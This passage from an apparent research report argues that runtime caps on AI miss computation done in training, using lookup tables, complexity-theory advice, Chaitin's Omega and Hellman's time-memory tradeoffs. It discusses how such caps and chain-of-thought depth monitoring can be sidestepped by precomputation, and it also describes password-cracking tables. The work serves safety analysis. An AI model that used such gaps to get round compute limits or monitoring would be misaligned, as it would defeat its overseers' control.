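# Precomputation and Compute Caps: Why Limits on Running Time Miss Trained Knowledge

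## What a limit on running steps is meant to guarantee

A runtime cap limits the number of computing steps a system may take between receiving an input and giving its output. Several researchers have proposed limits of this kind as a safety measure for advanced AI, hoping to keep a system from searching or planning for long, whatever its goals. A cap covers only the period after the input arrives, which computer scientists call the online phase. It doesn't cover the earlier offline phase, when someone can do work in advance (precomputation) and store the results. For today's AI models, the offline phase is mainly training, which can take months on thousands of chips. The finished model then answers a question in seconds or minutes.

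A system obeys a runtime cap T if, on every input x, it gives an answer and the number of steps it takes, t(x), is at most T. If inputs vary a lot in length, T can be a function of length, so that longer inputs are allowed more steps. A single input on which the system takes more than T steps breaks the cap, even if the average is below T. The definition does not refer to anything that happened before x arrived.

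### Steps, circuits and networks

A program is a fixed list of instructions, and a step is the execution of one elementary instruction, such as adding two numbers or reading one cell of memory. Which instructions count as elementary depends on the machine.

A Boolean circuit is a diagram of a computation, made of gates joined by wires with no loops. Each gate computes a single bit from one or two input bits, using a rule such as AND, OR or NOT. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor per gate, depth is roughly the running time, because gates that do not depend on each other's outputs can operate at the same time. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a task with inputs of many lengths needs a different circuit for each length, whereas a single program can handle them all.

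A neural network is close to a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. Its weights are the constants by which it multiplies those numbers, and training sets them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) works through a tiny example with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, one output, and 24 weights in total. One run takes 47 operations, counting each multiplication, addition and comparison with zero as one. The longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before has length 9.

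A single pass, or forward pass, is one run of the input through all the layers. In a language model, each pass produces one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model then adds that token to the text and runs another pass on the longer text. Engineers count this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

An ordinary language model has a built-in cap on the computation in each pass. The number of operations in a pass depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, and hardly at all on the difficulty of the question. The number of passes does vary, so a runtime cap on such a model mostly limits how many tokens it may write before it has to answer.

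### What the cap would buy

The argument for a cap is that it limits how many plans a system can examine. If examining one candidate plan takes at least c steps, the system can examine at most T/c plans in T steps. In a game with 30 legal moves at every turn, a budget of a million positions is enough to look four moves ahead (30⁴, or 810,000, final positions) but not five (more than 24 million). The same limit applies to any optimization that works by trying candidates and keeping the best.

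This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the system's goals. Nobody has to determine a system's intentions or trust its reports about itself, since a badly motivated system can examine no more candidates within the limit than a well-motivated one. But the argument relies on the easily overlooked premise that the system examines candidates only after the question arrives.

### Who has proposed such limits, and in what words

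Proposals in the literature are mostly looser than the formal statement, and they limit several different quantities.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an early version of this idea, which it calls "stunting". John Danaher, summarizing the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives as examples running an AI on slow hardware, reducing its memory and restricting its data. Bostrom saw a dilemma, because a system stunted too little may overcome the handicap, but one stunted too much is just another dumb piece of software. Slow hardware is not strictly a runtime cap, since it makes each step take longer without changing the number of steps.

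*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) recommends holding an artificial general intelligence to human limits, and suggests that it perform no more operations per second than a human. This bounds the rate of computation but not the total, so a system that obeys it can still spend a week on one question. The human figure is also very uncertain, since the two estimates the paper cites for the brain, 10⁸ instructions per second and at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, differ by nine orders of magnitude. The paper also recommends artificial delays so that the system takes at least as long as a person to process an image or make a choice, which sets a minimum time rather than a maximum.

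"Restricting the number of operations alone is insufficient," they write, because a machine might use better algorithms than the brain does. They also propose a limit on storage, calling anything above 10 Gb unsafe, because a system with that much room could carry an offline copy of Wikipedia. A storage limit also restricts how many precomputed results a system can hold, though they don't give this as a reason for either limit.

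The engineer Eric Drexler instead describes AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) writes that "competitive systems must deliver results in bounded times and with bounded resources". He is describing market pressure, and no one enforces a limit T. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes these bounds in its definition of an AI service, which delivers bounded results "using bounded resources in bounded time", unlike an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

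Drexler gives the safety argument in nearly the form set out above. Planning takes computation, so a developer who penalizes computation heavily leaves a system little scope for working out perverse plans. The developer can choose the penalty to shape the system, and it need not match any real price. But Drexler's pressures apply to training time and model capacity as well as to computation at run time, and Drexler notes in the same report that development can use information, computation and time "far beyond those required to perform a typical service". Drexler counts this as an advantage of separating development from use, but it also describes a large offline phase followed by an online phase that uses little computation.

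More recently, Anthony Aguirre has proposed limits that hardware could enforce. The chapter *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, describes a speed limit starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and chips that stop after a licensed amount of inference (running a trained model) and resume only when a regulator renews permission. The speed limit again restricts a rate, but Aguirre pairs it with a limit on total computation that includes training, so the proposal belongs with the legal thresholds discussed much later.

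In current safety work, the closest thing to a strict per-query bound is a limit on depth. When a language model reasons in written tokens, people can read them, and only the computation between one token and the next stays hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that if this hidden computation is shallow, long chains of reasoning have to appear in the text. Under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems have no low-depth circuits, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in one pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that current language models are weak at discovering multi-step strategies without writing anything down, and treats this weakness as a safety margin for monitoring. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want developers to report the depth of their models.

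Depth is better defined than "human speed", and the argument from it is probably the best one available for this type of limit. As with human speed, though, the measurement starts only after training, because Sheffield and colleagues treat a model's weights as constants wired into the circuit.

### A table that obeys the cap

Suppose a game has about a million possible positions, so 20 bits are enough to label each one. Let f be the function that takes a position and returns the best move, also written in 20 bits. Suppose the only known program for f spends three hours on each position playing out possible continuations, which takes about 10¹³ steps on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. A runtime cap of T = 10⁹ steps allows one second of work on that machine, so the program exceeds the cap by a factor of about 10,000.

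Someone who wants the answers anyway can proceed as follows.

1. Offline, run the slow program once on each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. This takes about 3.1 million machine-hours: 359 years on one machine, or 13 days on ten thousand.
2. Write the answers into a table, in the order of the inputs. At 20 bits each they fill about 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes, less than many photographs.
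3. Online, when a position arrives, read its 20 bits as an address, fetch the entry at that address and return it.

The new system gives the same output as the old one on every input, and it takes only a handful of steps, well under the cap. This result doesn't depend on a generous definition of a step. A primitive machine that had to scan the table from the beginning would read at most 21 million bits, and a Boolean circuit with the whole table built in would need tens of millions of gates. Both figures are far below 10⁹.

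The storage limit that Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest would not exclude this table of moves either, since 10 Gb could hold hundreds of copies of it. They also mention a much stricter figure from Alan Turing, 10 Mb, which would exclude the table of moves but allow a table of yes-or-no answers to the same million questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that any function of n bits has a circuit of depth about n if the circuit can be exponentially large, because it can store the correct output for every input. They therefore count only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. Sheffield and colleagues set a limit of 10²⁶ gates for the same reason. Their gates can be any function of two 32-bit values, so f, with its three hours of search per position, would be one gate and have depth one. A limit on size rules out gigantic tables, but it does not measure the work that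 went into choosing what the gates do.

The table becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Each extra bit doubles the number of entries, so at 30 bits the offline phase would take about 370,000 machine-years, and at 60 bits the table would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. A typed question of ten characters is already 80 bits in the usual encoding, so no one could build a language model by tabulating its answers. For precomputation to help with questions that nobody has listed beforehand, the stored material must be more compact than a list.

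### Few steps now, or little computation in all

A runtime cap ensures that a system runs few steps on a given query, but not that its answer reflects little computation. The counting argument for safety depends on the latter, at least if the aim is to ensure that no answer comes out of a long search. If little computation went into an answer from start to finish, then little of it can have happened online, but the reverse does not hold. The table runs few steps on each query, even though about 10¹³ steps went into every entry.

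The first claim still has some value. The table performs no search when a position arrives, and it has no move for a position outside its list. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) make a related point in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argue that a model that merely stores the correct output for each input can never be a mesa-optimizer, their term for a learned program that itself carries out an optimization when it runs. This should reassure anyone who fears a process that invents new plans as it runs. But a stored move may come from a search much deeper than the cap would permit at run time, and it was chosen to serve whatever objective guided that search.

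The same paper describes how the work moves from one phase to the other. If a training process penalizes running time, it has an incentive to work out useful heuristics itself and store them, where otherwise it might have produced a program that searches. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of the choice. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a program that can do x bits of optimization at runtime costs f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then benefits from

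(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Suppose P is a million bits, and instilling a runtime search that adds 20 bits in each situation takes 100,000 of them. With a thousand situations, pure precomputation supplies 1,000 bits to each, while the searching program gets 900 + 20 = 920, so a cap that forbids the search doesn't reduce competence. With a million situations, precomputation supplies one bit to each and the searching program gets 0.9 + 20 = 20.9, so the same cap removes nearly all of the system's competence.

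In this model, a runtime cap constrains a system that must handle a wide variety of situations, but barely constrains one that faces few enough to prepare for. The model probably overstates how much variety makes the cap effective, because it assumes that preparing for one situation is useless in every other. Real tasks share structure, so a heuristic worked out once can apply in many cases. The rest of this report examines how much the two claims can differ when inputs are too long to tabulate and the stored material is a set of trained weights.

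## Circuits and advice: what help prepared in advance can do

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time, memory or circuitry they take to solve, has had a model of precomputation since 1980. In this model, a machine reads the input together with a second string, called advice, and the computation used to prepare the advice is not counted. Karp and Lipton (1980), in *Some Connections between Nonuniform and Uniform Complexity Classes*, gave a definition of advice that *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes as "general (though controversial)". A runtime cap also leaves out computation done in advance, so theorems about advice also apply to what a runtime cap allows.

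### Circuit families and advice strings

The theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions about strings of bits, such as whether a number written in binary is prime. Each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a whole problem takes a circuit family, a list C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on in which Cₙ handles inputs of n bits. A circuit family is called nonuniform because its circuits need not be related. In the words of *Favorite Theorems*, "C27 may have no relation whatsoever to C28." An ordinary program, by contrast, is called uniform.

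P/poly is the class of problems that have circuit families of polynomial size, meaning that for some fixed k, the circuit Cₙ for inputs of n bits has at most nᵏ gates. If k is 3, a circuit for inputs of 1,000 bits can have up to a billion gates, while a table covering every such input would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

The definition of advice, as Arora and Barak (2007) give it in *Computational Complexity*, a draft textbook, is as follows. A machine M solves a problem in time T(n) with a(n) bits of advice if there are strings α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on, with αₙ exactly a(n) bits long, such that

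M(x, αₙ) = the correct answer for x

for every input x of n bits, and M takes at most some constant times T(n) steps. The same αₙ has to serve all 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so it can't just contain the answer to whatever question happens to arrive.

Polynomial-size circuits and polynomial-time machines with polynomial advice solve exactly the same problems. To replace a circuit family with advice, let αₙ be a description of Cₙ that lists each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, this takes about 42 bits per gate, or 42 million bits. The machine M is a general circuit simulator that reads the description and evaluates the gates one by one.

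To replace advice with circuits, we can lay out the machine's run as a grid in which each row holds the contents of its memory one step after the row above. Each cell depends on only a few cells in the row above, so a small, fixed piece of circuitry can compute it. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech describe the result as a circuit whose height is the machine's time and whose width is its memory. A machine that runs for T steps can use at most about T cells, so the circuit has on the order of T² gates, though a more careful construction needs only about T log T.

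This circuit still has input wires for the advice. Since αₙ is the same for every input of length n, we can fix those wires permanently at the right values. Arora and Barak call this hardwiring, and it doesn't make the circuit any bigger. Sheffield and colleagues likewise treat a language model's weights as constants in a circuit. A later section covers how far weights are a form of advice.

### One bit that no program can supply

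In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. If a program does halt, running it for long enough will show this. As the mathematician Gregory Chaitin explains in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, the difficulty is deciding when to give up on a program that is still running.

With advice, a version of this problem becomes trivial. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write the question "does program n halt?" as a string of n ones. There is only one question of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough. The machine checks that its input consists only of ones, then copies the advice bit to the output, which takes about n steps. No ordinary program can solve this version, because you could use it to find out whether any given program halts by looking up that program's number and writing that many ones.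 Arora and Barak give nearly the same example and note that circuits of linear size also suffice, because each needs only one hardwired bit.

The example depends partly on notation. A program 40 bits long can have a number around a trillion, so the question about it would be a trillion ones long. Covering all programs of up to 40 bits would take about two trillion advice bits, one for each program. These bits form a lookup table like the table of game moves, except that no general method could fill it in for all lengths with any finite amount of offline work.

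No developer could build such a system. Arora and Barak therefore consider only circuits that someone could construct. They require that a machine with very little working memory, proportional to log n, can produce the description of Cₙ from n. Under this rule, polynomial-size circuit families solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. Advice adds power only because the computation needed to produce it isn't counted. Real offline phases lie between these extremes, since they are finite but can be many orders of magnitude larger than the online phase.

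### Omega, or a great deal of information that takes forever to read

The answers to halting questions contain a lot of redundancy. Suppose someone wants to know which of a thousand programs halt. Recording a yes or no for each program would take a thousand bits, but *From Philosophy to Program Size* points out that it is enough to know how many halt, a number that fits in 10 bits. Someone with that number can run all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and then knows that the rest never will.

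Chaitin's number Omega extends this trick to all programs at once. Imagine choosing a program at random by flipping a coin each time the computer asks for another bit. Omega is the probability that the program eventually halts:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. For the sum to be a probability, no valid program may be the beginning of a longer valid one. Chaitin gives the example of a toy computer with only three halting programs, of lengths 4, 6 and 6. Its Omega is 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64, or 3/32, which is 0.00011 in binary. On a general-purpose computer infinitely many programs halt, and no program can produce all the digits of Omega.

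The first N bits of Omega, given as advice, are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt. Chaitin's procedure works in stages. Stage K runs every program of up to K bits for K seconds and adds up 2^(−|p|) for each program p that has halted so far. The total rises towards Omega from stage to stage. Once its first N bits match the advice, every program of up to N bits that will ever halt has already done so, because another would add at least 2^(−N) and push the total above Omega.

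A full table of answers for the same programs would take around 2^(N+1) bits, so this is an enormous compression. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) quotes the physicist Charles Bennett's description of the number as holding "an enormous amount of wisdom in a very small space". It also reports a calculation by Cristian Calude and colleagues that, for a particular machine, the first 7,780 bits contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem.

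But a system with a runtime cap cannot use the wisdom. Chaitin notes that the stage at which the first N bits become correct grows faster than any computable function of N, so the procedure will exceed any cap written as a formula in N once N is large enough. The table, by contrast, takes up a huge amount of space but gives its answers at once.

*Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives the first 64 bits of Omega for one concrete machine, which the researchers found by determining which of its programs of up to 84 bits halt. They had to check programs longer than 64 bits because many long halting programs can together affect the early bits. Most practical uses call for something between a full table and a maximally compressed string. The classic example is Martin Hellman's tables for breaking ciphers, described in the next section.

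### Replacing coin flips with a fixed string

A more ordinary use of advice is to remove randomness from an algorithm. Many fast algorithms make random choices as they run and have a small probability of error on each input. The class BPP contains the problems that such an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. By Adleman's theorem, every problem in BPP is also in P/poly. *Nonuniform Reductions and NP-Completeness* (2018) describes this as using nonuniformity as a substitute for randomness.

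Trevisan (2010) proves the theorem in two steps in *CS254*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. The first step makes errors very rare by running the algorithm k times with fresh coin flips and taking the majority answer. If each run errs with probability 1/3, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/18). For 40-bit inputs, 512 runs bring this probability below 1 in 2⁴¹.

In the second step, treat all the coin flips for those 512 runs as one long string r. For any particular input, fewer than one in 2⁴¹ of the possible strings leads to a wrong answer. There are 2⁴⁰ inputs. In the worst case, each input has its own separate set of bad strings, and even then the bad strings for all the inputs together make up less than

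2⁴⁰ × 2^(−41) = 1/2

of the total. So more than half of all strings give the right answer on every one of the roughly trillion inputs. Choose one of them, store it as advice, and the algorithm no longer needs to flip coins. The same argument works at every length, with an error bound of 2^(−(n+1)) against 2ⁿ inputs.

Testing whether a number is prime gives a small practical example. The Miller-Rabin test uses a randomly chosen candidate number to look for evidence that the number being tested is composite (has smaller factors). If it is composite, at least three quarters of the possible candidates will provide that evidence. For numbers of up to 32 bits, of which there are more than four billion, a program can store the candidates 2, 7 and 61 instead of choosing at random, because at least one of the three works for every composite.

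Trevisan points out that the proof only establishes that a good string exists, and that nobody knows how to find one efficiently. But a string chosen at random has a better than even chance of working, and doubling the number of runs to 1,024 reduces the chance of a bad string to less than one in four trillion. The difficulty is being certain that a string works on every input. A good string may therefore take almost no work to produce, since someone can get one by flipping coins for a few seconds. It may also be unnecessary, because most researchers conjecture that P and BPP are equal, in which case an ordinary program could do without both the coins and the advice.

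### How much a short string can do

A counting argument limits what advice can do. A fixed program with S bits of advice can receive 2^S different advice strings, and each string determines the program's answer to every input. The program can therefore compute at most 2^S different functions, however long it runs. A Boolean function on n bits assigns a yes or a no to each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. To be able to compute them all, the program needs at least 2ⁿ bits of advice, which is the length of a full table of one function's answers.

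When n = 40, the length of a five-character word in the usual encoding, a full table has 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion bits. This takes up 137 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. With one gigabyte of advice, or 8 billion bits, a program can compute at most 2^(8 billion) of the 2^(1.1 trillion) possible functions. That fraction, written as a decimal, has more than 300 billion zeros after the point.

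Allowing mistakes doesn't change this much. If the system only has to be right on 90% of inputs, each advice string works for the function the system computes with it and for every function that differs from that one on at most a tenth of inputs. By standard estimates, that is about 2^(0.47 × 2ⁿ) functions per string. Covering every function therefore still takes about 0.53 × 2ⁿ bits of advice, or 73 gigabytes for n = 40.

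Claude Shannon proved the corresponding result for circuits in 1949. As Beame (2008) states it in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, most Boolean functions on n bits need circuits of at least about 2ⁿ/n gates. For n = 40, this is about 27 billion gates. Arora and Barak prove a slightly weaker version in a few lines. There are at most s^(3s) circuits with s gates, because each gate has a limited number of possible types and input sources. If s is 2ⁿ/(10n), that number is at most 2^(0.3 × 2ⁿ), a negligible share of the 2^(2ⁿ) functions. A circuit that contains the whole table needs on the order of n × 2ⁿ gates, so for most functions no circuit is dramatically smaller than a table.

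This bound also explains why nobody can improve on Omega by finding a short advice string for halting that is quick to use. For each large n, a very slow program can go through all the tables in order until it finds a function h that no circuit with fewer than 2ⁿ/(10n) gates computes. For any input x, a program only a little longer than x can compute h(x), then halt if the answer is yes and loop forever if it is no. Knowing whether that program halts therefore gives the value of h(x). If polynomial advice let a fast machine answer all halting questions, h would have small circuits, which contradicts how h was chosen.

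Results about "most functions" make a weak safety argument because a typical Boolean function is like a table filled in by coin flips, with no pattern to exploit, and no one would train a system to compute it. The functions people care about, such as good moves in a game or correct translations, have structure. The counting argument doesn't identify any useful function that needs a large circuit, and finding one has proved extremely hard. Arora and Barak wrote in 2007 that after two decades of work, the best lower bound for any problem in NP was only 5n gates.

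### Could short advice make all searching easy?

NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a short proof that a fast program can check. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Checking one choice is easy, but with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices to try. Many scheduling, design and planning problems belong to NP, and a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for all of them. Most researchers believe that P is not equal to NP, which would mean no ordinary program solves SAT in polynomial time.

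That belief concerns uniform programs. In *Turing machines that take advice* (1982), Karp and Lipton raised the possibility that P and NP differ but SAT is still manageable, because for each length ℓ a "very short program" handles every formula of that length in ℓ² steps. Arora and Barak imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that searches for a small circuit for formulas of up to 100,000 variables and manufactures it as a chip. Whoever owned the chip could break any encryption scheme that didn't use a huge key. The project would be an enormous offline phase, but each later use of the chip would satisfy a strict runtime cap.

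Karp and Lipton's theorem is the main reason to doubt that such circuits exist for all lengths. It concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts with NP. A first-level question asks whether there is a y such that a fast check succeeds, like asking whether a puzzle has a solution. A second-level question asks whether there is a y₁ such that the check succeeds for every y₂, like asking whether a player has a move that wins against every reply. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Researchers expect every level to contain problems that the levels below do not. Karp and Lipton proved, with an improvement by Michael Sipser, that if NP is contained in P/poly, the hierarchy collapses to its second level, so that two alternating quantifiers can express everything that any fixed number can.

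The proof turns on a change in the order of two phrases. Start with a statement of the form

for every u there is a v such that φ(u, v) is true,

where φ is a logical formula, and suppose that SAT has small circuits. A circuit that says whether a solution exists can also be used to find one. Set the first variable to true and ask whether the rest of the formula still has a solution; if it does not, set the variable to false, and go on to the next. So there is a circuit w, still of polynomial size, that takes φ and u and outputs a suitable v whenever there is one. The original statement is then equivalent to

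there is a circuit w such that for every u, φ(u, w(φ, u)) is true.

If the original statement is false, some u has no suitable v, so no circuit can output one and the new statement is false too. The new statement belongs on the second level because it starts with "there is", w is short, and simulating w is fast. Repeating the exchange reduces longer alternations to two.

The exchange is precomputation in logical form. The first statement allows a separate search for each u, while the second requires a single object, fixed before u arrives, that works for every u. Karp and Lipton showed that if such an object always existed for NP problems, many problems that look harder than NP would be easier than expected.

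This is evidence because most complexity theorists would be astonished if the hierarchy collapsed, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. If P equals NP, every level of the hierarchy equals P, so the collapse happens anyway and the theorem rules nothing out. *why we lose sleep some nights* (2012), a post on Lipton's own blog, lists it among the results that would disappear in that case. The same 1980 paper contains a related result, credited to Albert Meyer, about EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. If all of EXP had polynomial-size circuits, EXP would equal the second level of the hierarchy. Arora and Barak conclude that if P equals NP, some problems in EXP have no polynomial-size circuits. Even if ordinary search were easy, then, polynomial-length advice would not be enough to solve those problems in polynomial time.

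Cryptographers rely on this kind of evidence. They often define a cipher as secure only if it resists attackers who have advice, so that the definition allows for an attacker's earlier preparation. *Non Uniform Computation*, a handout for an MIT cryptography course, raises the worry that such attackers can solve even undecidable problems, and cites Karp and Lipton as indirect evidence that interesting problems can still be hard for them.

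The theorem is much less reassuring about any particular system, because it applies only to circuits that are correct on every formula, at every length. A circuit that solved 99% of the formulas engineers meet in practice, or one that worked perfectly up to 100,000 variables but not beyond, would not imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The imagined chip is therefore consistent with everything Karp and Lipton proved.

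### What time and length can bound

A runtime cap alone excludes very little, since a cap of a few times n steps allows every function of n bits whose table fits in memory. Adding a limit of S bits on stored advice guarantees that a system running a known program has at most 2^S possible behaviours, which is a tiny fraction of all conceivable behaviours for inputs long enough to matter.

The restriction limits the number of possible behaviours, but not which one is chosen. Suppose a planning program's strategy is determined by a 40-bit setting, stored as advice. One developer sets the bits by flipping coins. Another tries all 2⁴⁰ settings, spends a million steps evaluating each one, and keeps the best, which takes about 10¹⁸ steps. The counting argument for a runtime cap, that a system can examine only T/c plans, covers what both programs do after a question arrives, but not the trillion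 strategies the second developer compared beforehand.

No fixed number of steps of work corresponds to a bit of advice. A single bit can record whether some program halts within 10²⁰ steps, while a gigabyte can be noise. Bennett proposed logical depth, described in a later section, as a measure of the work stored in a string. Running time and file size are much easier to measure, but an inspector who measured only those could not tell the two developers' programs apart.

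## Trading memory for running time

Many designs fall between storing nothing and storing a full table. A system of this kind keeps some precomputed data and does some work when the question arrives. A time-memory tradeoff gives the online time T that the system needs with S bits of stored data. The classic example is function inversion, for which researchers have found good methods and proved some limits.

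### Running a function backwards

Let f be a function that takes a whole number from 1 to N and returns a number in the same range. Computing f(x) from x takes one step. The task is to invert f, which means finding an x with f(x) = y for a given y. A website that stores f(password) instead of the password relies on this task being hard, since a thief who copies the stored values must invert f to log in. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2019) point out in *The Function-Inversion Problem* that breaking ciphers and forging signatures are also special cases. They show that searching a long text for a phrase with the help of a small index is essentially the same problem.

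An offline algorithm can evaluate f any number of times and stores S bits of advice about it. An online algorithm then receives the advice and y, and has T steps to find x. Both algorithms treat f as a black box, meaning that they can evaluate it but can't exploit its internal structure.

At one extreme, full search stores nothing and tries x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If f is random, T tries succeed with probability about T/N. At the other extreme, a full table lists an x for every possible y, so x can be looked up at once. For N = 2³⁰, or about a billion, the search takes up to a billion steps. The table takes a billion steps to prepare and fills 4 gigabytes.

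### Permutations, where one walk around the cycle is enough

The problem is easiest when f is a permutation, so that every number is the output for exactly one input. Applying f repeatedly from any number eventually leads back to that number, so the numbers form cycles. The solution x is the number just before y on its cycle, but applying f only moves forwards along the cycle.

Martin Hellman published a solution in 1980, which Nayebi, Aaronson and colleagues (2014) explain in *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice*. Offline, walk around each cycle and mark every s-th number, storing with each mark the mark before it. Then, when y arrives:

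1. Apply f repeatedly, starting from y, until the walk reaches a marked number.
2. Look up the previous mark, which is s places further back and therefore behind y.
3. Apply f repeatedly from there until the result is y. The last number before y is x.

Take the numbers from 1 to 16, and let f(x) be the remainder when 3x is divided by 17. The cycle is

1 → 3 → 9 → 10 → 13 → 5 → 15 → 11 → 16 → 14 → 8 → 7 → 4 → 12 → 2 → 6 → 1.

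Marking every fourth number gives 1, 13, 16 and 4. To invert 11, we apply f once and reach 16, which is marked. The previous mark is 13, and applying f repeatedly from there gives 5, then 15, then 11. So x is 15, which is correct because 3 × 15 = 45 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17.

The two walks together take s evaluations of f, and there are about N/s marks. A cycle shorter than s needs no marks, because a walk from y returns to y in fewer than s steps. Researchers in this field ignore factors as small as log N, so they use S for both the number of stored entries and the number of bits, and the rule becomes ST = N. For N = 2³⁰ and s = 2¹⁵, the marks take up about 250 kilobytes, about 16,000 times less than the full table, and each inversion takes about 33,000 steps instead of a billion.

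### Hellman's chains

Most functions are not permutations. If f has random values, about 37% of the numbers are not outputs, and many others are outputs for several inputs. Walks no longer follow cycles that together cover every number, so Hellman used chains instead. The offline phase builds s chains, each by applying f t times from a random starting number, and stores only the first and last numbers of each chain. The online phase applies f up to t times starting from y and checks each result against the stored last numbers. If one matches, it goes back to the start of that chain and applies f until y appears, and the number before y is x.

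This works only if y lies on one of the chains, and a single table can't cover many numbers. *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (Dinur and Golovnev, 2025) explains why. When two chains reach the same number, they merge and stay identical from then on. A table of s chains covers about st numbers, so each step of a new chain lands on one of them with probability about st/N, and over t steps the chain merges with probability about st²/N. Once st² reaches N, a new chain will probably merge with an old one and add little. At that point the table covers about N/t numbers, or one in every t.

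Merging also causes false alarms, in which the walk from y joins a stored chain that does not contain y. The algorithm then reaches an endpoint, replays the chain, fails to find y and has to continue.

Hellman's remedy was to build about t tables, each using a slightly different version of f. Table i might use fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(f(x)), where hᵢ is a simple permutation such as adding i and wrapping around at N. Inverting fᵢ at hᵢ(y) gives an x with f(x) = y, so every version can be used to invert f. Chains from different tables may pass through the same number, but they separate at the next step because their functions differ. Each table therefore covers its own nearly random selection of the numbers, and t tables together cover a large share of them.

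Storing t tables of s chains takes S = st entries. Searching t tables with up to t evaluations in each takes T = t² steps. Since st² = N,

S²T = (st)² × t² = (st²)² = N².

For N = 2³⁰, setting both s and t to 2¹⁰ gives 1,024 tables of 1,024 chains, each 1,024 steps long. The chains contain 2³⁰ steps, so preparing them takes about as much computation as one full search. The endpoints and starting points take up about 8 megabytes. An inversion then takes about a million (2²⁰) evaluations, compared with up to a billion for a full search.

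Doubling the memory S divides the online time T by four. With 32 times as many stored chains, which take up about 250 megabytes, the online work falls from a million steps to about a thousand. The offline work stays at roughly 2³⁰ steps, because the chains get shorter as their number grows.

Rainbow tables, which Philippe Oechslin introduced in 2003, are a practical version of the method. They use a different tweak at each position along a chain, instead of one tweak per table, so two chains merge only if they reach the same number at the same position. They need about as much memory and time as Hellman's tables, and attackers have widely used them to crack passwords. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) names them as one reason websites now "salt" passwords. The site adds a random string to each password before applying f, and stores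 that string beside the result. With a million possible strings, an attacker has to prepare for a million different functions. This variety defeats precomputation, as it does in the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues.

### Functions with very common outputs

Hellman assumed that f is random, and his method fails for some functions. Suppose f sends half of all inputs to 7. Each step of a chain then has an even chance of landing on 7, so nearly all chains merge within a few steps.

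In 1991 Amos Fiat and Moni Naor found a method that works for every function. They measured the difficulty by the collision probability q, the chance that two randomly chosen inputs have the same output, and proved that a version of Hellman's tables achieves

S²T = N³q.

For a random function, q is about 1/N, and the formula gives Hellman's N² again. For the function that favours 7, q is at least a quarter, and the formula gives no saving unless S is close to N.

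Fiat and Naor therefore dealt with common outputs separately. Offline, the method evaluates f at about S random inputs and stores the results. This sample very probably includes every output that has more than about N/S inputs leading to it. When building and following chains, the method steps around those outputs. Online, it first checks whether y is in the sample, and searches the chains only if it is not. With the common outputs gone, the effective collision probability falls to about 1/S, and so

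S³T = N³.

If memory S and time T are equal, each is N^(3/4), or about six million for N = 2³⁰. Hellman's method needs about one million of each, but only for functions that behave like random ones.

*Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* (2023) improves on this rule when memory is scarce. The offline and online phases both generate the sample from the same random seed instead of storing it. The sample then takes up no stored advice, so it can be as large as the online running time allows. This lowers the collision probability to about 1/T and gives ST = N^(3/2). With S = 2²⁰ and N = 2³⁰, Fiat and Naor's rule gives T = 2³⁰, which is no better than full search, while the newer rule gives 2²⁵. The drawback, as Dinur and Golovnev point out, is that the online algorithm has to hold the regenerated sample in working memory, where it takes up more room than the advice.

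Neither method helps when S is far below √N, and Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul list this range as an open problem. But researchers are still finding improvements for related tasks. *Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) covers the task of finding every x that leads to y, not just one. If there are k of them, the earlier general method takes about (N/S)³ × (k + 1) steps, and the new one takes about (N/S)³ + (N/S)² × k. For N = 2³⁰, S = 2²⁵ and k = 1,000, this reduces the number of steps from 33 million to about one million.

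### Finding two numbers with a given sum

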